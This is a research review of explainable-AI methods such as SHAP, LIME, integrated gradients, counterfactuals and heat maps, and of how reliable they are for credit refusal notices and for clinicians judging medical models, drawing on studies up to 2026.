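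Grouping related inputs helps with some of this. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a card's balance, its limit and the percentage used as one block, because any two of them determine the third. Replacing all three together prevents impossible card records, but the new card record may still be an odd match for the rest of the file. The lender also still has to work out which of the three figures to name in the notice.

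Grouping also reduces computation. For each comparison applicant, exact Shapley values take 64 runs of the model with six blocks, but over a million with twenty separate inputs. Software therefore approximates the values. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and estimates the shares with a weighted regression, while Deep SHAP calculates shares for small parts of a network and passes them back through the layers. Images are much harder because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and adding them one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs. Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, whatever the number of pixels. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes to explain an image network.

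The hardest problem is that these methods point to inputs such as pixels and words, which often don't work as reasons. A lender can put "missed payment" straight into a letter to an applicant, but not the brightness of one pixel. Highlighting a whole region of an X-ray is better, though the doctor still has to guess whether the network responded to its brightness, texture or outline. Even words, which have meanings, can be hard to interpret. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that sorts questions by type, they found that the name "Charles" pushed the network towards expecting a yes-or-no answer. That is useful to a developer, but it wouldn't make sense as a reason to anyone else. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

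### Which method suits whom

| Method | Access needed | What someone has to choose | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Outputs | Comparison group, treatment of absent inputs | Lenders choosing reasons for a notice; loan officers; validators, over many cases |
| LIME | Outputs | Size of the neighbourhood, words or patches to vary | Developers and validators looking for suspicious inputs |
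| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Baseline | Developers and validators of networks; specialists who can read the image |
| Counterfactual search | Outputs; gradients help | Measure of distance, permitted changes | Applicants; staff checking a file for errors |

An applicant should rarely see raw shares. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from international insurance supervisors of an insurer telling a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. Most people would take this to mean that a clean history would cut the premium by 40%, which is generally wrong. SHAP suits an American notice better because the lender only has to name the main factors, while a counterfactual is more useful in a European explanation.

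Patients get the least from these methods. A counterfactual from a model that predicts diabetes might tell a patient that a lower insulin level would have reduced their risk score, but this describes the model, and lowering their insulin wouldn't necessarily make them healthier. A doctor can put such a statement in context. For validators looking for systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend large-scale statistics over individual explanations.

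### Improvements in 2026

Some of the most useful work of 2026 makes the assumptions behind these methods explicit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports feature attributions. They argue that a ranking of features is hard to interpret without knowing the reference used and how the method defines a feature's absence. A bank could add the checklist to its model documentation at almost no cost.

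Sudjianto and Burakov offer credit analysts a new measure of how much one part of a file changes the risk of default once the rest is known. Suppose 10% of applicants with otherwise identical files default, and this applicant's card record raises the estimate to 20%. The card record then multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. In their simulation, the best estimates almost always got the direction of the effect right when it was substantial. They stress that the measure is not a reason for refusal, because it describes the risk of default and not how the model reached its score.

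A single explanation may not narrow down how a model could behave on other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it does, and study models that work on tables of data. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions with no limit on how sharply they can change. For example, a lender using such a function could tell an applicant that it would have approved them with £20,000 of debt, but the model could still refuse them at £19,000.

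The same methods become informative when the model is simple enough, for example when its trees are shallow or its output can't change faster than a known rate. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's stability to an explanation. That information has to come from the model's design or from separate tests, since a better explanation method can't supply it.

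## Do these explanations describe the model accurately?

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a deep network's output to check SHAP's against, so they test explanations indirectly. They compare methods, run one method several times, try to make it produce misleading explanations, or prove what it can and cannot reveal. A lender can make a fairly reliable, narrow claim about one applicant's score if it does enough computation and chooses its comparison group in advance. Claims about how the model would treat a different applicant are much harder to support.

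### When two methods disagree

For the two-unit model, Shapley values and integrated gradients divided the same drop in score differently but ranked the inputs the same way. On real data, explanation methods often rank the inputs differently as well. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. The data included 1,000 loan applicants from the German Credit dataset, with 20 inputs each, and 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each.

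For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which has more inputs. They disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a much simpler model. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and a related gradient method had almost no correlation when they ranked single pixels (0.001).

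The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure slightly different things. But the people who use them often have no good way to choose between them. Of 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into such conflicts. In a separate study, participants chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their stated reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. Fourteen participants had met the problem in their own work, and 12 of them either relied on a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve it. That is a small group, but lenders' staff face the same choice when they write refusal notices.

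One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control during training. This would spare staff some choices between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree on an unfaithful explanation, so it is doubtful that this training makes explanations more accurate unless it also makes the model simpler.

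### When one method disagrees with itself

More recent work has found that SHAP can give conflicting explanations for the same prediction. The records used to fill in absent inputs are usually only a sample, and the explanation can change with the sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, with a new sample of 100 records each time. They tested decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer, a deep network designed for tabular data.

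| Data | Cases explained | Inputs | Top factor changed at least once in five runs | Top factor differed between any two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 8.1% of cases | 4.4% of comparisons |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Arrhythmia (heart rhythm) | 84 | 278 | 54.8% | 36.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

The last row should worry lenders most, because it comes from the larger of the two credit datasets. There, the model predicts which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, and only 6.7% do. The order of the factors is probably unstable because, for many borrowers, their shares are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. The shares barely changed between runs, so a validator who looked only at the size of the changes would conclude that SHAP was stable. But a borrower who receives a list of factors without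 numbers could get a different list from one run to the next.

In an extreme case from the German data, the network gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three factors were the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credits. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. No factor was in the top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas the typical applicant in that dataset had three factors that appeared that often.

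Lenders can reduce the problem by using more comparison records. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs produced different sets of top three factors in 49% of comparisons with 100 records, but in only 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, the differences almost disappeared when Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set. Computing time is not much of an obstacle for a lender that explains refusals one at a time. A run with 100 records took about 24 hours for all 9,000 borrowers on one graphics processor, or just under ten seconds each.

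Some software uses a popular shortcut that compresses the training data into a small set of typical records. This makes explanations almost identical from run to run, but it can make them less accurate. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three factors differed from those based on the full data in 89% of comparisons with this shortcut, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Rerunning an explanation therefore tests whether it is stable, but a stable explanation may still poorly describe the model's behaviour relative to the real population.

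Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models and explained the same cases again. On the two smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. These changes are not necessarily errors, because two equally accurate models can rely on different factors. If a bank refuses someone a loan in May, retrains its network, and refuses them again in June, it could give them two different lists of reasons that are both correct.

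### When the lender has something to hide

A dishonest lender can also produce these failures on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) introduced a kind of attack in which a developer builds a model that detects the artificial inputs SHAP and LIME rely on. The model discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to the artificial ones, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. Günther and colleagues list further methods of manipulation published up to 2026, along with research showing that auditors have difficulty checking local explanations afterwards.

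A lender can also mislead people without a trick like this, by choosing which explanation to give. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that makes software to detect skin cancer and the doctors who use it mostly want the same thing, so the company has good reason to pick the most helpful explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused have opposed interests, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. This gives the bank a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge. The bank decides on the method, the comparison group and the settings, and an outsider can hardly tell whether it chose them honestly or to suit itself.

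Bordt and colleagues add that testing the explanation doesn't help much. An examiner without access to the model can check little more than whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with access would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to trust the bank's discretion at all should forbid black boxes for that use and require inherently interpretable models.

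This argument is strongest for feature attributions, where several conflicting lists of features can all be defensible. It is weaker for counterfactuals, because a court can have someone enter the changed figure and see whether the decision changes. But the bank can still mention one true counterfactual and leave out another that would be easier for the applicant to achieve.

The law has also changed since 2022, when Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment makes it riskier for a company to give a misleading explanation, because an authority or court may see what the company keeps secret. American lenders face less scrutiny of this kind.

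Discrimination is the hardest thing to detect from explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and argue that post hoc methods by their structure cannot certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. That seems right for an examiner who sees only explanations, since the developer could have shaped the model to produce harmless-looking ones. An examiner who can compare outcomes across thousands of applicants can check for discrimination without relying on explanations.

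### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives 0 points to the comparison applicant, who earns £30,000, and 4 points to a refused applicant, who earns £50,000. With a single input, both SHAP and integrated gradients must attribute all 4 points to income. But the model could reach that score in different ways:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
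|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (comparison) | 0 | 0 |
| £45,000 | 3 | 6 |
| £50,000 (applicant) | 4 | 4 |
| £55,000 | 5 | 2 |

Another £5,000 of income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Someone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models, so they will be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't solve this, because a person who answers "more income helps" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time about model A and 30% about model B. The two figures always add up to 100%, as they would for someone who had never seen the attribution.

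*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and the reference, and if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually present as strengths. For any such method, two models can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a change in the input. A large share for an input therefore doesn't mean that raising the input raises the output, and a share of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores it.

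The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the inputs must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the comparison data must lie further away. The authors expect the result to hold also for whole-number inputs that take more than a few values. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to bend between the comparison data and the case, as model B does. Networks built from the units described in the first section are flexible enough even when fairly small, so the theorem covers a typical deep network that scores loans or reads medical data. It doesn't cover a scorecard, because a scorecard's effects are straight lines.

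This result concerns the worst case. A bank's actual network may behave like model A almost everywhere, and a bank that constrains its model so the score never falls as income rises has ruled out model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They recommend changing the input many times and running the model each time. To learn whether more income would help an applicant, for example, a lender would raise the income figure and check the score.

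*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature attribution, which gives each input one number, cannot represent even some simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. Attributing the output to groups of inputs solves the problem for those functions, which is another reason to group related inputs, as Sudjianto and Burakov do.

### What one explanation reveals about other cases

The newer result from Günther and colleagues covers more methods, including counterfactuals. They compare two groups of models. The first contains every model that the recipient considers possible and that gives this applicant this score. The second contains only the models in the first group that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is uninformative if the second group can still treat any finite set of other applicants in every way the first could.

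Decision trees of unlimited depth show how this happens. SHAP's shares depend only on the average score and on the model's scores for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one feature, such as income. A deep enough tree can isolate each of a thousand other applicants in its own tiny region and give them any scores, without changing the parts that determine the shares. Günther and colleagues prove that the same freedom remains after any finite number of explanations. This is a problem for a validator who hopes to understand a complex model by reading many local explanations.

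A counterfactual shows the applicant a change that would have led to approval. If it is guaranteed to be the closest such change, the applicant also learns that no smaller change would have worked. But practical software searches by rules of thumb and doesn't guarantee this, so its counterfactuals reveal only the model's outcome at a single point.

An uninformative explanation can still be accurate. In a generalised additive model, which adds together a separate curve for each input, SHAP gives the exact contribution of each curve to a score, relative to that curve's average. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is still uninformative for these models if the curves can have any number of steps, because we can't infer anything certain about the next applicant's score from an accurate account of this one's. A US refusal notice only has to account accurately for the score of the applicant who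 was refused.

This result is unfavourable to ordinary deep credit networks, because their developers don't usually know how sharply the output can change. Its implications for boosted trees are less clear. The theorem is favourable to single trees of limited depth, but this guarantee probably means little in practice for a lender's ensemble. Although each tree may be only three to five levels deep, 200 of them added together are equivalent to one tree that could be hundreds of levels deep. The same reasoning applies to medical models that use tables of test results, but the proofs don't cover images or text.

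The standard is also very strict, because Günther and colleagues ask what the recipient can rule out with certainty. They do not address what the recipient could conclude with high probability, which supervisors accept for most things, including a bank's estimates of default. Given this result, a bank should not present explanations as proof of how its network behaves, but they can still be useful evidence about where to look for problems.

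### Evidence in favour

Proofs can establish that explanations may fail, but not how often they do in lending. The most direct test on credit models dates from 2022, when FinRegLab and Stanford researchers evaluated open-source methods and seven technology companies' tools on models of consumer credit risk. Some of the tools reliably identified the inputs that drove a refusal, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended heavily on which tool the lender chose and how its staff used it. This fits the later findings on SHAP, in which the number and choice of comparison records determined whether the list of factors was stable or nearly arbitrary.

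Other results support the same modest claim. On the German Credit and diabetes data, the factor with the highest average share came first in about 96% of individual runs, even though the model was a deep network and each run used only 100 comparison records. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, errors in the model seldom changed the leading reason.

*SHARC* (Vadrevu, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to use SHAP for regulatory capital. It applies SHAP to stressed value-at-risk, an estimate of what a portfolio could lose in a crisis. A Gaussian process, which is a machine learning model but not a deep network, predicts an average return and a volatility for each stock market. A formula turns these predictions into a loss figure, and SHAP divides that figure among the predictions. Vadrevu tested this on three hypothetical crises and reports that the markets assumed to fall furthest contributed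 most to the loss, as they should if the explanation is faithful.

The test was less conclusive than that suggests. In the scenario of a war in West Asia, Hong Kong's market falls by 45% and the eurozone's by 40%, yet SHAP identifies the eurozone market as the main driver. There may be a good reason, such as the way the formula combines the markets, but then the size of a market's fall is a poor check on SHAP's results. SHAP also explains only the final formula, which a supervisor could read anyway, not the model that made the predictions. Vadrevu stresses that the shares account for "every basis point" of the result. This is the adding-up property that Bilodeau and colleagues examined, and a supervisor can't use it to work out what would happen to the loss if a market fell further.

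### Is this the accuracy the law requires?

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to connect the methods directly to the law in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They read the AI Act as requiring all explanations to be faithful and stable, with short ones for people affected by a decision and detailed ones for technical documentation. They score ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as these and combine the scores. SHAP ranks first under every provision they consider. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, SHAP scores 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, is second with 0.68.

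The ranking depends on some generous scores. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and Sovrano and colleagues revised each one based on the literature. SHAP received 4 out of 5 for stability and LIME received 1, although Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's leading factors can change even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If SHAP had LIME's stability score, its total for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors. If it also had LIME's score for resistance to manipulation, which seems fair because the same attack fools both, its total would fall to 0.60, putting it in fifth place. Sovrano and colleagues tested their ranking against changes in the legal weights, but not against changes in these scores. They do warn that a high score does not prove compliance and that the scores only compare the ten methods with each other.

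Their more useful point is that different provisions require different things. In a 2024 study of European law, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues likewise found that each area of law requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully provide those properties, especially correctness. The same is true across the duties described earlier.

A European applicant is entitled to learn which principles the company actually applied. A tested counterfactual can be completely accurate for the exact case it describes, and the theorems give no reason to doubt it, because the lender has run the model on that case. It misleads an applicant who assumes that it also holds for nearby cases. The lender can largely prevent this by running the model on those cases too and giving a range, such as "any debt below £20,000, if your income stays the same".

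Validators need the most from explanations but can rely on them least, because they need to know how the model behaves across all applicants, and both theorems apply to that question. An attribution can alert them to a suspicious factor, but they should check it by changing the inputs and comparing outcomes. The American guidance of April 2026 doesn't include this step.

An American refusal notice requires less, because the lender only has to name the principal factors. The ranking is the weak point, since a lender could rerun SHAP until it produced a convenient list. A lender should therefore fix its comparison group in advance, use as many records as possible, and name only factors that stay near the top across several runs. That policy fails for the German applicant whose top three kept changing, but savings, the checking account, the size of the loan and credit history had similar typical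 shares across the five runs. The lender could name all four, and the official commentary considers more than four unlikely to help.

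## Do explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes?

An explanation helps a doctor decide whether to follow a deep network's prediction if it makes wrong predictions easier to spot. The FDA relies on explanations working this way when it exempts software whose advice a professional can independently review. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong predictions with and without explanations. The explanations often made clinicians more willing to follow the software but rarely helped them catch its errors. The same techniques have been more useful to researchers who study a model across thousands of images.

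### How a heat map is computed

The usual explanation of a model's reading of a medical image is a heat map, also called a saliency map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a common way to make one. The method works on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each part of the image matches the filter's learned pattern. DenseNet-121, a network that researchers often use for chest X-rays, ends with 1,024 feature maps, each typically only 7 by 7.

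Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a diagnosis, y, would change if the numbers in feature map Aₖ rose slightly. The average of these gradients over the grid becomes the weight of that feature map:

αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells, and their weights for pneumonia are 0.5 and −0.2.

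| Part of the X-ray | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Software enlarges this grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the lower right red. This heat map shows the radiologist where the evidence for pneumonia came from, but not what it was. Feature map 1 might respond to cloudy lung tissue or to the wire of a heart monitor lying across the lung, and the picture would be the same. Even if it responds to cloudy tissue, pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same part of a lung, so the location doesn't show why the network gave one diagnosis rather than the other. The heat map also leaves out the upper left, where the evidence counted against pneumonia.

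A radiologist who sees the right spot light up may well assume that the network saw what they see there.

### Two tests of the maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They started with a simple model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation. They then replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successive layers until nothing learned was left. A heat map that looks the same afterwards can't reflect what the network learned. In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from networks trained on correct labels.

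Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation produces sharp outlines, and Guided Grad-CAM combines those outlines with Grad-CAM. Both turned out to be largely independent of the weights and the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Yet in *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), a short companion to the original Grad-CAM paper, its developers reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions.

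The randomisation test can mislead when a photograph contains one prominent object, because the map from a random network may pick out that object too, and so resemble the map from a trained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be useful, and passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights in some way.

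Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven widely used methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung, and three others outlined them independently to provide a human benchmark. One measure was the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist and a heat map each mark 100 pixels and 50 coincide, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

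Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is not surprising given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. These are often the findings a radiologist would most want help with.

But a low overlap could mean either that the heat map misrepresents the network or that it correctly shows the network used something other than the disease. If a network relied on a mark in the corner of the image, a perfectly faithful map would score zero. Saporta and colleagues therefore measured whether a doctor can use the map to find the disease, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

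### Clinicians and a biased model

The most informative experiment on heat maps is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

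Each participant first assessed two patients unaided. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%.

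| What participants saw | Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard ones raised it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, accuracy fell to 61.7% with biased predictions alone and to 63.9% when heat maps were added. That difference of about two points was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heat maps may have helped somewhat, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than with no model.

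The form of the explanation probably contributed to this. A patient's age has no location in an X-ray, so a heat map can at best highlight areas that reflect it, such as the bones. The clinician has to notice that these areas are irrelevant to pneumonia and then work out what the highlighting means. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

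Participants were answering a survey and might have been more careful with real patients. But they had more time than many clinicians do. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen over-reliance on such models.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis by describing what it supposedly found, which a heat map cannot do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group had no help. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

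Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. This is the best result for explanations among the recent trials. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on individual decisions don't really support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 30.6% if they saw little explanation. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases instead of 15). The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but was not significant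 in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five suggestions. They followed the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, perhaps because a long list seems complete. These percentages are rough, since GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong in only seven cases. Still, they give some reason to question the FDA's exemption, which favours lists of options over single recommendations.

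The exemption also favours software that cites its sources, and citations have a similar problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases with a supporting citation and 34% without one. But when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 35% of cases with a supporting citation, compared with 92% without one. Answers with supporting citations may also have been more convincing in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. A doctor who sees a real source behind an answer may still stop checking whether it fits the question.

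Experience seems to offer doctors some protection against a model's mistakes. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues asked lay people whether photographs of moles showed cancer, and asked primary care physicians to list possible diagnoses for skin conditions. MIT's medical engineering institute, IMES, reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians in the same way, and they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

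Medical students are closer to the lay people. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 of them, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none. This is worrying for hospitals that hope explanations will make up for inexperience.

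### Higher trust and better judgement

Reviews of the whole field report better results than these trials. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement in diagnostic performance and four found no significant change.

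Many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they had AI help, so their results don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a model that included heat maps, but the predictions alone might have produced the same gain. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same predictions with and without explanations.

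Explanations don't always increase clinicians' trust in a model, and higher trust is a benefit only if the model deserves it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review in which clear and clinically relevant explanations increased trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it. That finding is about presentation, and a company can present a wrong prediction as clearly as a right one. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation in clinical experiments has changed how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, but not necessarily their ability to tell good advice from bad.

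Explanations can raise average accuracy without making people better at catching a model's mistakes. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they corrected was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. If the model were right in 80 of 100 cases, participants would get about 64 cases right without explanations (56 by following good advice and 8 by correcting bad advice) and about 67 with them. The gain comes from following good advice more often, so it would disappear if the model were wrong most of the time.

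So a maker that wants to show its explanations support independent review should report what doctors do when the model is wrong. Neither a single accuracy figure nor a survey of trust provides this information.

### Explanations as an auditing tool

In 2020 many research groups reported deep networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that these networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. The training data often combined images of COVID-19 patients from one source with images of other patients from another. The researchers trained networks on similar data, with 408 images of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images of other people from a single American hospital system. Any consistent difference between the two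 collections would predict the disease perfectly. Janizek explains in Allen School (2021), a University of Washington account of the work, that this lets a system "learn to recognize datasets" instead of the disease.

The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers got an idea why from heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place on it to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a generative network to make ordinary X-rays look like those of COVID-19 patients and the reverse. The generative network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also added or removed the letters.

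The researchers then tested these clues by swapping the letters between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of someone without the disease. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction they expected, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds. Without these experiments, the highlighted letters would have been only a reason to suspect a shortcut.

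Heat maps are less useful when the shortcut has no particular location. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five networks for detecting melanoma, including two from smartphone apps. For each network, they trained a generative model to produce counterfactual images, which are versions of a real photograph altered just enough to change the prediction. Each photograph yielded one image that the network rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists independently studied thousands of these images without knowing how the network had rated them, and recorded the differences within each pair.

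The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the networks' predictions also depended on hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole photograph was. The researchers tested the effect of pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one network, DeepDerm, more likely to predict a benign mole and the app Scanoma more likely to predict cancer. A heat map would hardly have shown this, because the tint covers the entire picture.

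Darker surrounding skin made the networks more likely to predict cancer. The counterfactual images could not show whether skin tone or lighting caused this, because the generative model may change both together. The images also reveal only patterns that a dermatologist can see and name, and a network may use others.

An audit can be much simpler when a model's inputs already have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. In this model, a visit from a priest was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A validator who finds this in a list of important inputs can see, without a generative model, that the predictions might fail in a hospital where priests visit at other times.

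### The "false hope" argument

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known case against relying on explanations to support decisions about individual patients. With a heat map, the doctor has to guess what the network found in the highlighted region, and people tend to guess that it found whatever they would have looked for. The explanation can therefore reassure the doctor without indicating whether the prediction is right. MIT News summarises a related point, that current techniques can describe broadly how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions.

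Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, on data like the training data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), a reply from researchers in Amsterdam, accepts some of these concerns but argues that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the technology. Cinà and colleagues (2025) appraise seven of the main arguments in the debate and note that explanation techniques are too varied for a simple answer. That is a fair objection to some of the criticism, because the difficulty with highlighted pixels doesn't directly apply to a model that uses blood tests and lists the results that most influenced its prediction.

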